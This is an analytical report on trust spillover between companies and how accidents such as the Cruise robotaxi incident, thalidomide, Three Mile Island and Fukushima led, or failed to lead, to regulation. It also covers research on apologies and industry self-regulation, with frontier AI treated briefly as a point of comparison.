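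A new technology is in a weaker position than mining. Many people have no firm opinion of it, like the undecided people in the GM food survey, and it has no long safety record to set against an accident. Its early incidents also have high signal value, because nobody yet knows how many accidents are normal. All of this applies to frontier AI, so its developers can probably expect to lose trust faster than they gain it.

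## How one company's failure damages others

*Spillover* is the loss of trust or legitimacy that organisations suffer because of another's failure. The Swiss cheesemakers, for example, lost trust over a rival's contaminated cheese. Spillover can be bad enough to make competitors cooperate, as chemical companies did after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India.

Outsiders rarely know how a particular company is run, but they know what kind of company it is, so when one insurer turns out to be dishonest, they draw conclusions about insurers in general. Paruchuri and Misangyi (2015), in *Investor Perceptions of Financial Misconduct*, divide this reaction into two steps. Investors first extend the blame from the guilty firm to its industry, and then decide how far each of the other firms shares it. Someone might conclude that insurers are generally greedy but that their own is not.

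### Why suspecting an innocent firm can be reasonable

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 25% chance that an industry is lax, meaning that half its firms hide accidents, and a 75% chance that it is sound, meaning that only 5% do. Before any news, the chance that a given firm hides accidents is:

0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.16

Then one firm is caught hiding an accident. This is much more likely to happen in a lax industry, so by Bayes' rule the chance that the industry is lax rises from 25% to 77%. The chance that any other firm hides accidents is now:

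0.77 × 0.50 + 0.23 × 0.05 = 0.40

The outsider's suspicion of an innocent firm has more than doubled, to 40%, although nobody has learned anything about that firm directly. Suppose an inspector who catches 80% of the firms that hide accidents checks this one and finds nothing. The outsider's estimate of the chance that it hides accidents falls to about 12%, lower than before the scandal. If the outsider thinks the inspector would pass any firm, the estimate stays at 40%.

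So spillover isn't necessarily a mistake, and a credible check on each firm can stop it.

### The Skandia scandal

In 2003 the Swedish public learned that executives at Skandia, one of the country's largest insurers, had received enormous bonuses and had flats renovated at the company's expense. In *Undeserved loss*, Jonsson, Greve and Fujiwara-Greve (2009) studied how the damage spread by tracking customers' withdrawals from Swedish investment funds. Customers also withdrew money from companies that had no part in the wrongdoing, and companies that resembled Skandia were more exposed to these withdrawals.

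In *The Skandia Scandal*, Greve adds that each mention of the scandal led customers to withdraw money from Skandia itself, which took three years to recover. Greve suggests that further mentions may have either told more people about the scandal or made more people lose patience.

Withdrawals are stronger evidence than the survey answers used in most research on trust, because customers acted on their opinions. But this was one scandal in one country, and people also leave investment funds for reasons unrelated to trust, such as a falling stock market.

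### When rivals gain

A scandal can also help competitors, because they may win the guilty firm's customers. In *When an industry peer is accused of financial misconduct*, Naumovska and Lavie (2021) looked for both harm and benefit to competitors among 242 American software companies between 1991 and 2001. During those years, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, took action against 16 of the companies for misrepresenting their finances. For each case, the researchers compared companies' share prices over three days with the prices they would have expected without the news.

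In INSEAD Knowledge's *When Scandal Hits, It Pays to Resemble the Villain*, Naumovska reports that the accused firms lost about 31% of their market value on average, or $447 million. Their rivals lost about 2%, or $78 million each. An accused firm had about 76 rivals, so if those averages hold, the rivals together lost almost $6 billion, about 13 times the accused firm's loss.

Whether a rival gained or lost depended on how similar its products were to the accused firm's. The researchers sorted the companies' software into 464 functions and scored each rival's overlap with the accused firm from 0 to 1. The average was 0.26. A rival with an overlap of 0.59 lost roughly half a percentage point more than an average one. The damage shrank at higher overlaps, and rivals above about 0.9 gained, though only five or six per scandal were that similar.

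Moderately similar firms suffered most because they resembled the failed firm enough to share the blame but not enough to take its customers. This qualifies the lesson from Skandia, where resemblance did harm.

Investors also needed expertise to tell the firms apart. Hedge funds and mutual funds bought more shares in the accused firm's closest rivals, while banks and insurance companies did not. Most people know far less about an industry than a bank does, so they are probably more inclined to judge it as a whole.

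*Financial Misrepresentation and Its Impact on Rivals*, which covers other industries, finds that when a firm was accused, its rivals gained if competition was weak and lost if it was strong. One likely reason is that in an industry with few firms, each rival picks up a larger share of the customers who leave. The damage to rivals was greater when the accusation was more severe and when the rivals were *opaque*, meaning hard for outsiders to assess. In the calculation above, the opaque firms are those that no inspector has checked.

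Frontier AI has a few companies selling similar products, so a scandal at one could send customers to another if people can tell the companies apart. But share prices measure expected profits, not public permission. A company could win its rival's customers and in the same year face a strict new law because of what the rival did.

### Cruise and Waymo

Two companies ran driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2023. Cruise belonged mostly to General Motors, and Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. On the night of 2 October a human-driven car hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Its sensors didn't detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

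Cruise's response to the collision hurt the company more than the collision itself. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, describes a video call the next morning with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator. Cruise's employees summarised the accident without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but technical problems kept that part from playing. The written report that afternoon also left out the dragging. Cruise gave the regulator the full video the same day but didn't correct the report, and another report ten days after the accident still didn't mention the dragging.

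On 24 October 2023 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test cars without a driver. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists the legal grounds, which included the vehicles' performance and the misrepresentation of safety information. The suspension had no end date. Cruise could still test with a human safety driver, but it paused all its operations.

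The federal regulator fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. That November, Cruise admitted to submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. In December, GM (2024) announced it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business.

The evidence that the cover-up ended Cruise is indirect. GM blamed the time and money needed to expand and an "increasingly competitive robotaxi market", and expected to save more than $1 billion a year. Ford and Volkswagen had closed their own self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 without any comparable scandal. But the suspension took Cruise's driverless cars off the road while its main competitor kept operating, which must have made the business look even less attractive.

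Waymo grew from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026 (Oh, *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). By the end of October it was operating in 15 American cities and planning to open in London and Tokyo (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). It raised $16 billion in February at a valuation of $126 billion, and it still depends on investors' willingness to keep funding it. The Alphabet division that contains Waymo and several smaller ventures lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million.

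This looks like the software result, in which a very close substitute gained from a scandal. After October 2023, Waymo was the obvious alternative for San Francisco passengers who wanted a driverless taxi.

### What the public thinks of robotaxis

Many people remain wary of driverless cars despite Waymo's growth. In a University of Southern California survey of 1,280 people in Los Angeles County between February and May 2026, only 5% had used a driverless taxi service in the period the survey asked about, and most doubted that the cars were safe (*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars*, 2026). A Texas poll reported by Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, found support for self-driving vehicles, but also demand for stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies.

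In October, Broderick (2026) reported in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* that Americans may be warming to robotaxis. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that Americans' general impression of Waymo declined during the year, while the share who would consider using it rose. This may be another case, like mining, of people accepting an industry they don't much trust.

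People in the cities Waymo hopes to enter next are warier. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that 73% of Britons were uneasy about driverless cars, the highest share in the eight countries. Most Londoners felt uncomfortable too, but they tended to believe that the cars would one day be as safe as human drivers, according to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*

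All these polls date from 2026, so they can't show how much of the unease, if any, comes from Cruise. The case does show that Cruise's failure did little damage to Waymo's legal position or business.

### What kept the damage to one company

California gives each company its own permits, so the DMV could suspend Cruise's without affecting Waymo's. It did so 22 days after the collision, without needing a new law. The same day, the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) repeated the city's request that the state Public Utilities Commission reverse its "unlimited expansion" of autonomous vehicles in general, but Waymo kept its permission.

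The permits probably worked like the inspector in the calculation. By suspending one company and leaving Waymo on the road, the DMV in effect told the public that it had seen a difference between them. That reassures only people who believe the DMV would have acted against Waymo too if it had reason to.

But the permits also left the decision with the state. The commission allowed the expansion without first imposing the safety requirements that San Francisco's officials had wanted. Waymo's survival therefore shows that it kept its legal licence, but is weaker evidence of whether the city's residents would have granted it a social one.

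Safety data gave people another way to tell the companies apart. California publishes collision reports by company, and Waymo publishes comparisons of its crash rate with that of human drivers. Waymo (2026) quotes one of its investors as saying it had "significantly fewer serious injury crashes" than human drivers. The investor has an interest in Waymo's success, but anyone can examine the record behind the claim, and regulators and journalists are the most likely to do so. Most people in Los Angeles still doubted the cars' safety after years of these figures, so the data can't have reassured the public much.

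Cruise's report also shows a weakness of safety data: it usually comes from the company. People can use it to tell an honest firm from a dishonest one only if someone outside the company can check it, as a video made possible in this case.

The kind of failure also mattered, perhaps more than the permits. Hiding an accident is evidence about one company's managers. If the DMV had concluded that no driverless car could reliably detect a person underneath it, separate permits would have given Waymo little protection. After the Three Mile Island accident, regulators tightened the rules for nuclear plants generally, even though each plant had its own licence. Comparing only two companies can't settle how much Waymo benefited from the permits, the data, the type of failure or its luck in not having a similar accident that autumn.

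### From mad cow disease to genetically modified crops

Spillover can also reach an unrelated technology when the same officials vouch for both. In 1986 British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease"), a fatal brain disease that cattle caught from feed containing the remains of other cattle. For ten years ministers told the public that British beef was safe, and in 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger on camera.

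In March 1996 the British government announced that ten young people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that the most likely cause was exposure to BSE. The new form has since killed more than 170 people in Britain. Lord Phillips's official inquiry concluded in 2000 that the government had not lied, but that its campaign of reassurance had been a mistake and had left the public feeling betrayed.

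Later in 1996 the first large shipments of genetically modified (GM) soya arrived in Europe from the United States. American exporters had mixed it with ordinary soya, an ingredient in many processed foods, so shoppers couldn't easily avoid it. Officials said there was no evidence it was harmful, roughly what they had said about beef. In Britain the same ministry was responsible for supporting farmers and for much of food safety.

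The European Union approved no new GM crops or foods between October 1998 and May 2004. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block approvals until there were rules for labelling and tracing GM products. Nobody had shown that an approved GM crop had injured anyone. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the moratorium had caused undue delay.

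BSE had discredited food safety officials, so people could no longer rely on their reassurance to tell safe food from dangerous food. They had to judge GM crops by other things, such as who profited from them. Shoppers got very little of the benefit, most of which went to farmers and seed companies.

The timing makes this explanation plausible, but some facts fit it badly. A cheap, clearly labelled paste made from GM tomatoes went on sale in British supermarkets in February 1996 and sold well for years after the BSE announcement, until opposition to GM food surged in 1998 and 1999. Britain had by far the most BSE, yet it was not one of the five countries that led the block. Denmark had been wary of genetic engineering since the 1980s, long before the BSE crisis. But distrust of regulators wasn't confined to Britain, because BSE also embarrassed the European Commission, whose handling of it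 the European Parliament criticised in 1997.

BSE most likely made official reassurance useless once other things had turned people against GM food, but did not turn them against it by itself. The tomato paste also suggests that labels mattered, since people were willing to buy a GM product when they could choose it. Labelling rules came into force in April 2004 and approvals resumed the following month, but the large British supermarkets had already removed GM ingredients from their own-brand food.

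## How a single accident becomes a law, or fails to

California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits only 22 days after an accident because state law already gave it the power to do so. A government that needs a new law usually takes much longer and often never passes one. The severity of the accident is a poor predictor of whether a law will pass.

In political science, a *focusing event* is a sudden, visible, harmful event that moves an issue up the political agenda. According to *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, such events can alert people to possible future harm and mobilise groups to fix failed policies, but their effects vary between periods and policy areas.

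### Policy windows

The idea grew out of work by the American political scientist John Kingdon, whose book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) asked why officials take up some issues and ignore others. Kingdon interviewed people in and around the US government who worked on health and transport, and concluded that three things develop largely separately:

- *Problems* are the conditions that officials think they should do something about. An accident can add one overnight.
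- *Policies* are the proposals that civil servants, academics and lobbyists draft and revise, sometimes for years before anybody powerful is interested.
- *Politics* covers elections, the public mood and who has a majority.

A *policy window* is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. *Policy entrepreneurs*, Kingdon's term for people who have put years into a proposal, watch for a window and present their proposal as the solution to whatever problem has come up. The window closes when the public loses interest, officials feel they have done enough, or nobody has a workable proposal.

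Kingdon didn't think crises usually create an issue from nothing. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare summary of his book, powerful symbols and policymakers' own experiences mostly reinforced existing concerns. People who worked on transport mentioned crises more often than those who worked on health, partly because transport gets less public attention between crises.

### What Birkland measured

In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Birkland examined earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. To measure attention separately from legislation, Birkland used news coverage and testimony at congressional hearings. The testimony showed whether Congress had taken an interest in a disaster, who had appeared and what they wanted.

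Congressional hearings after earthquakes focused more on preventing future damage than hearings after hurricanes did. Seismologists and engineers were already organised when an earthquake struck, and used each one to ask for research and safer buildings. Congress set up a national earthquake programme in 1977. Hurricanes had no comparable group of experts, so witnesses mostly talked about relief money, and Congress paid for the damage but did little to reduce the damage from the next storm.

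Oil spills show how much a ready proposal matters. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Congress had been arguing for some 14 years about who should pay for spills, so it had draft bills on hand, and President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later. In 2010 the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing more than ten times as much oil. Congress held dozens of hearings. The House of Representatives passed a bill on drilling safety that summer, but the Senate never voted on it. The main law that followed, in 2012, dealt with how to divide the fines.

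Hearings are an imperfect measure, because a committee chair can call one to embarrass an opponent or to look busy. Serious nuclear accidents are also too rare for any statistical method to reveal much about them. Individual cases are more useful for seeing how an accident leads to a law.

### Thalidomide and the bill that was already there

American drug law had changed after a disaster once before. In 1937 a company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for infections, using a solvent related to antifreeze. The company had tested the liquid's taste but not its safety, which the law didn't require, and about 100 people died. John Swann, the historian of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains in the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* that Congress already had stalled bills before it. In 1938 Congress passed the Food, Drug and Cosmetic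 Act, which made companies prove to the FDA that a new drug was safe.

When Estes Kefauver, a senator from Tennessee, opened hearings on high drug prices in 1959, nobody had to prove that a drug worked. At one hearing, a former drug company executive said that some products didn't work. Kefauver's bill of April 1961 would have required proof of effectiveness and weakened drug patents to bring prices down. The industry, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed it.

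President Kennedy's administration wasn't much help at first. Wilbur Cohen, who handled legislation for the health department, recalled in an interview, the National Library of Medicine's *Wilbur J. Cohen* (1974), that the bill had been "problem number 37". When Kennedy asked him to work out a compromise with Kefauver on patents, Cohen refused to do so without a direct order. He argued that Kefauver's agreement was worthless because Kefauver's opponents controlled the committee.

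Cohen instead negotiated with the drug industry's lawyer and an aide to its allies in the Senate. Without telling Kefauver, they agreed on amendments that weakened the bill enough to get it out of committee. Kefauver denounced the "secret meeting" on the Senate floor in June 1962, and the health secretary then disowned the amendments. With the congressional session running out, the bill looked likely to die.

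Thalidomide was a sedative that a German company began selling in 1956, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in 8,000 to 10,000 children, many of whom had hands growing from their shoulders or feet from their hips. In September 1960, an American company, Merrell, applied to sell it in the United States. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept sending the application back, despite pressure from Merrell.

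The thalidomide disaster didn't become a focusing event in the United States when it happened, or even when the facts came out. The manufacturer withdrew the drug in Germany in late 1961, after two doctors independently traced birth defects to it. In the spring of 1962 the heart specialist Helen Taussig, who had seen affected babies in Europe, told the FDA and then Congress. The press ran a couple of reports and dropped the subject.

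A Kefauver aide then gave the *Washington Post* the story of Kelsey's resistance, only weeks after the bill had been gutted, as the reporter Morton Mintz recalls in Nieman Reports. His article ran on 15 July 1962. It presented Kelsey as a heroine who had helped Americans narrowly escape a tragedy, and the rest of the press followed. Seventeen days later, a Senate hearing revealed that Americans had not entirely escaped. Merrell had given doctors 2.5 million "experimental" pills to hand out. The FDA eventually counted 17 affected babies in the United States. In about seven of those cases, the parents had obtained the drug abroad.

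On 1 August, Kennedy sent the Senate seven amendments to strengthen the bill. Both houses passed it unanimously, and Kennedy signed it on 10 October. He signed it 87 days after the article, but 18 months after Kefauver introduced the bill and about three years after the hearings began.

The new law's most important rule, that companies had to show "substantial evidence" that a drug worked, had little to do with thalidomide, which did work as a sedative. Thalidomide was unsafe, and Kelsey had kept it off the market under the old law's safety rule. Other provisions were more closely related to the disaster. Patients in drug trials had to give informed consent, companies had to test drugs on animals before people, and the FDA had to approve a drug before it could be sold. Under the old law a drug could go on sale automatically if the FDA failed to act within 60 days.

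Time's *New Drug Law* (1962) credited the law to the national shock, not to Kefauver's investigation. Cohen agreed that thalidomide got the law passed but argued that the earlier negotiations decided its contents, since Congress could have just passed a bill against thalidomide. Cohen was defending those negotiations 11 years later and had forgotten many of the details. Still, the law's contents support the claim, because the effectiveness rule came from the hearings and Cohen's team had drafted much of the August package earlier.

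The disaster was not enough to pass everything in Kefauver's original bill. Congress left out the price controls, as FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* notes, although lower prices had been the reason for the investigation. Frightened voters wanted safe medicines, and lower prices would not have eased their fear.

### Three Mile Island and the regulator that could act alone

After the Three Mile Island accident, most of the change came through rules rather than a new statute. Congress had created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in the mid-1970s to separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. By 1979 the commission could already write safety rules and refuse licences, and since 1977 it had also had the authority to station its own inspectors at plants.

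The accident began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. A pump failure shut the reactor down, and a relief valve opened to let off pressure but then stuck open. NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the control room instruments showed the valve as closed. The staff did not realise that cooling water was escaping and reduced the emergency supply because other readings suggested that the reactor had too much water. The top of the core overheated and part of it melted. The roughly 2 million people living nearby received an average radiation dose about one-sixth of that from a chest X-ray.

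A presidential commission reported on the Three Mile Island accident in October 1979. In June 1980, 15 months after the accident, Congress raised the maximum fine for a violation from $5,000 to $100,000 and tied licences to emergency planning. Over several years, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required better valves and instruments, had operators retrained, placed at least two inspectors at every plant and made utilities rehearse for emergencies with local authorities. The industry also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to police itself.

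The change in attitude may have mattered more than any single rule. In *Regulatory Impact of the Three Mile Island Unit 2 Accident* (1989), John Ahearne, who chaired the NRC after the accident, wrote that its main casualty was the "comfortable mutual resolution of problems by technical professionals" that the regulator and industry had previously enjoyed. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* argues that the accident pushed federal law and standards towards greater strictness until 1985. But it also describes efforts to streamline licensing, so the industry got some of what it wanted.

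The effect of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident is easy to overstate. American utilities had already almost stopped ordering reactors because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly. The effect of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster is also uncertain. Hoffman and Durlak (2016), in *The Shelf Life of a Socio-Technical Disaster*, found that the number of reactors operating worldwide levelled off at around 430 after 1990, but they couldn't tell whether the cause was Chernobyl or a saturated market.

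### Fukushima, one accident and several governments

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the power lines to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. A tsunami about 15 metres high then flooded the backup generators in the basements of the plant, which was designed for waves of 5.7 metres. Three reactors melted down. Governments everywhere learned about the accident at the same time, so the differences in their responses must come largely from something other than the accident itself.

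Germany had been arguing about nuclear power since the 1970s, and the Green party had grown partly out of protests against it. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law in 2002 to phase nuclear power out. Angela Merkel's centre-right government reversed course in the autumn of 2010, adding 196 years of permitted operation to the 67 that the country's 17 reactors had left between them, an average extension of 11.5 years per reactor (Skea, Lechtenböhmer and Asuka, 2013, *Climate policies after Fukushima*).

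The Fukushima accident began five months later. Within days, Merkel's government took the oldest reactors offline. On 27 March, her party lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for almost 58 years, to a coalition led by the Greens. On 30 June, 111 days after the accident began, the German parliament voted by a large majority to keep eight reactors shut and close the other nine by 2022. An energy crisis delayed the last three closures until April 2023.

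Hoffman and Durlak give three reasons why the accident had such an effect in Germany. Renewable energy companies were eager to replace nuclear power. Anti-nuclear organisations persuaded people that Germany resembled Japan, another rich country known for its engineering. A government-appointed ethics committee treated nuclear power as a moral question, while other official reports treated it as a technical one.

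French and American officials described Fukushima as a technical problem that better preparation could solve. British officials described it in much the same way. Their review concluded that the accident was a singular event, extremely unlikely in northern Europe, and Britain made only small changes to its rules.

| Country | Nuclear share of electricity | Policy before the accident | Policy afterwards |
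|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 27% | Had just extended reactors' lives | Closed eight at once and the rest by 2023 |
| Britain | 21% | Planned new reactors | Still planned new reactors |
| France | About 75% | Relied on nuclear power | Little change |
| Japan | 30% | Planned to expand to 50% or more | Planned to reach zero, then restarted reactors |

(The figures for Germany, Britain and Japan are for 2009 and come from Skea and colleagues.)

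The table helps separate the accident's effect from that of earlier politics. Policy barely changed after the accident in Britain and France, which had no powerful anti-nuclear movement. Germany had such a movement in 2010, before the accident, but its government still extended the reactors' lives. The government closed them only when both factors were present. The accident therefore seems to explain why Germany changed course in 2011, and earlier politics why it chose a phase-out. Much of the law in effect restored the 2002 plan.

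The positions of the main parties may explain the pattern. In Britain the two largest both favoured new reactors, so a voter alarmed by Fukushima had no obvious way to punish the government, while Merkel's voters did. How much a country needed nuclear power doesn't explain the pattern. Skea and colleagues point out that Britain produced about 80% of its energy at home and had the least need for reactors of the three countries they studied, yet it was the only one still firmly committed to building them.

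Japan's experience after the Fukushima accident suggests that even a severe nuclear accident may not force a country to give up nuclear power. Japan had to evacuate about 300,000 people, and in a government poll in August 2012, nearly half the respondents wanted to end nuclear power by 2030. The next month the government announced that it would aim for zero in the 2030s, but the Cabinet never fully adopted the plan. The opposition won that December's election and dropped it, and reactors began to restart in 2015. A more durable reform separated the nuclear regulator from the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

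Hoffman and Durlak studied only a few countries, chosen partly because they had responded differently, so their work can't prove much. *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies* (Bernardi, Morales and colleagues, 2018) covered 12 democracies over two years, using news reports, surveys and parliamentary records. Its analysis suggests that accidents are more likely to change policy when intense protest matches public opinion and major political allies back it. Intense protest was more likely where opponents could build on an existing debate and organisations. The paper offers these as hypotheses for others to test, but both fit Germany.

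A government can also respond to an accident by writing plans. Hoffman and Durlak borrow the sociologist Lee Clarke's term "fantasy documents" for plans that justify continuing a dangerous activity by making its risks look controllable. The term is useful but a little unfair, since using it means assuming that nobody can control the risks, which is in dispute. Some of the post-accident plans for flood defences and backup power probably made reactors safer.

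### Do accidents make bad laws?

Critics usually complain that laws made after accidents are aimed at the last accident and exaggerate how likely it is to happen again. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how this exaggeration could arise even if everyone involved is fairly sensible. People tend to judge how common a danger is by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the *availability heuristic*. A vivid accident supplies the example. People talk about it, others take the talk as a sign that the danger is serious, and doubters may keep quiet to avoid looking heartless. Each round makes the danger seem more plausible, a process Kuran and Sunstein call an *availability cascade*.

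Kuran and Sunstein's best-known example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built beside a chemical dump. Alarm about it in 1978 helped produce Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up toxic waste, in 1980. They argued that the evidence of harm to residents was weak, and that the government spent heavily on a modest risk while neglecting larger ones. Politicians find it hard to resist a cascade, because voting against a safety law after an accident looks like indifference to the victims.

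Critics make similar arguments about the thalidomide law. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls it an example of "crisis-driven regulatory panic". It notes that thalidomide doesn't cause birth defects in rats and mice, the usual laboratory animals, so the animal tests the law required could have missed the drug that prompted it. The drug does cause them in rabbits, which regulators later made a standard part of such tests. The law also had drawbacks for patients. *Orphans in the Market* links it to the problem of "orphan" drugs, treatments that companies had little reason to develop because the new trials were expensive and few people needed the product.

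Although the response to Three Mile Island also looks excessive when judged by physical harm alone, the accident was good evidence that the industry didn't learn from its near misses, which is reasonable to regulate even if no one has died. Trained operators misread their reactor for hours, and their instruments misled them. A valve like the one that stuck open at Three Mile Island had stuck open at a plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, and operators there had made a similar mistake, but nobody warned the staff at Three Mile Island.

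That case also raises a difficulty for the remedies Kuran and Sunstein proposed, which were to insulate civil servants from mass demands for new rules and to give the public an easily accessible scientific database on risks. Insulation helps when officials are right, as Kelsey was, and the FDA's support allowed her to hold out against the company. But before 1979 the NRC was already well insulated from the public and on comfortable terms with the industry, and it missed the warning from Ohio. Kuran and Sunstein accept that cascades can do good as well as harm.

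The main reply to the overreaction criticism is that some sensible reforms can't pass in normal times. The costs of regulation fall on a few companies that know what they stand to lose and can hire lawyers to negotiate, while the benefits are spread over millions of people, most of whom will never know that a rule protected them. Kefauver spent three years collecting evidence and still couldn't get his bill out of committee intact. Unless something frightens the public, the companies usually win, so a reform postponed until a calmer moment may never pass.

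This is a strong argument for passing laws after accidents, but not for passing any particular one, because an accident can help a bad proposal pass as easily as a good one. The better post-accident laws seem to be those worked out beforehand, so that legislators were not inventing a remedy in a panic. Some of that work can also address dangers other than the one behind the latest accident. Cohen read the history of the 1938 law and asked what would still matter in 10, 20 or 30 years, since "next time it isn't gonna be thalidomide". He settled on a legal standard for good manufacturing, which would apply to every drug. Germany's nuclear phase-out is harder to defend in this way, because its reactors faced no comparable tsunami and closing them removed a source of low-carbon power. Its supporters answer that Fukushima showed that even a highly competent country can overlook a danger.

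### A checklist for any incident

These questions can be asked about an accident in any industry, including AI. They come from a few famous cases, so they are more useful for explaining why a law is unlikely than for predicting that one will pass.

- **Can people picture the harm and name its cause?** Facts in an official file, or in a short news report, may not be enough.
- **Do people believe it could happen to them?** Officials who can persuade the public that the accident was peculiar to another country or company will face less pressure.
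- **Had someone already written the remedy?** If not, the work of drafting may outlast the public's interest.
- **Is there an organised group that wants it?** The group needs to still be pushing when the reporters have left.
- **Who has the power to act?** A regulator with broad powers can move without a vote. Otherwise there has to be a majority that wants the law or is afraid to oppose it.
- **Can the opponents live with some version of it?** If they can't, they need to be too weak to block it.
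- **Would the remedy prevent anything besides a repeat of the same accident?** This has little effect on whether a law passes, but a great deal on whether it is worth having.

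## How industries have regained permission

An accident can change the law within months, but people may go on distrusting the industry for decades. Companies have tried to regain trust by apologising, writing codes of conduct, inspecting one another and accepting limits set by outsiders. Psychologists have tested apologies most closely, because an apology is easy to stage in a laboratory.

### Apologies and denials

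Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, asked 200 students to imagine hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a videotaped interview in which the recruiter confronted the applicant with an accusation from her last firm that she had filed a tax return understating a client's income.

The researchers filmed four versions with actors. In two, the applicant had supposedly not known the tax rules well enough, a failure of competence. In the other two, she had supposedly done it on purpose, a failure of integrity. She then either apologised and promised it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

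An apology generally worked better than a denial when the accusation was about competence, and a denial worked better when the accusation was about integrity. The difference appeared in how honest the students thought the applicant was, whether they would hire her and how much responsibility they would give her, but not in their ratings of her competence or their general willingness to take a risk on her.

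Kim and colleagues argue that people judge competence and honesty differently. Someone who has played a difficult sonata well must be able to play it, and one bad night doesn't prove otherwise. Bad evidence counts for more when people judge honesty. Dishonest people behave honestly most of the time, so one theft is stronger evidence than a hundred honest days. Admitting incompetence therefore does little damage, and people give some weight to the promise to improve. Admitting dishonesty gives people strong evidence against the person, and they have little reason to believe a promise from someone dishonest.

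A second experiment, with 444 students, added a ruling from the state accountancy board that the applicant was guilty or innocent, and produced the same pattern. Students also trusted her less when the ruling contradicted what she had said. But when she was guilty of deliberately filing a false return, they rated her about the same on most measures whether she had lied or confessed, so the results give a dishonest person little reason to confess.

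Neither response repaired trust completely. Kim and colleagues also measured a separate group of students' trust in the applicant just before and just after the accusation. Students who heard an apology or a denial trusted her much more than this group did just after the accusation, but generally less than it did before.

These were students who spent a few minutes judging a job applicant they didn't know, but research on companies has found something similar. Fuoli et al. note that advisers on crisis communication usually recommend an apology, but they found that a denial repaired trust in a company better even when there was strong evidence of its guilt. *An Empirical Examination of Organisational Trust Recovery* compared six ways for organisations to win back customers and found apology and denial the most effective. Saying nothing is a poor choice because, as Ferrin, Kim and colleagues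 found in *Silence Speaks Volumes* (2007), it neither disputes the accusation nor promises any improvement.

A company that denies something true takes a large risk, because regulators, journalists and courts may have years to find the evidence. In the laboratory, the truth came out once and had no further consequences.

Unlike a job applicant, a company can also change how it works and let others check. Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi report that people find an apology more sincere when it mentions changes in procedure. Gillespie and Dietz (2009), in *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure*, argue that an organisation has to show that it is trustworthy and put constraints in place that make a repeat of the failure difficult. The constraints matter most after a failure of integrity, because people can rely on them without believing anything the organisation says.

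It may also matter who proposes the constraints. In experiments in Japan, Nakayachi and Watabe (2005) found that people trusted a company more after a scandal if it volunteered for monitoring and penalties than if it was forced to accept them. An industry that volunteers for rules shows good intentions, but it can also make those rules weak.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry wrote its own rules. In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The disaster came during a long decline in the industry's reputation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites industry polls in which favourable opinion in the United States fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, while unfavourable opinion rose from 40% to 58%. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, although those living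 within a few miles of a plant did.

The chemical industry's American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded at the end of the 1980s with Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained over 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce their waste, for example, but did not specify by how much. Each company set its own targets and graded its own progress, and its chief executive signed the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the time of King and Lenox's study, the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

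King and Lenox tested whether this worked, using the toxic emissions that 3,606 American chemical plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in its part of the industry.

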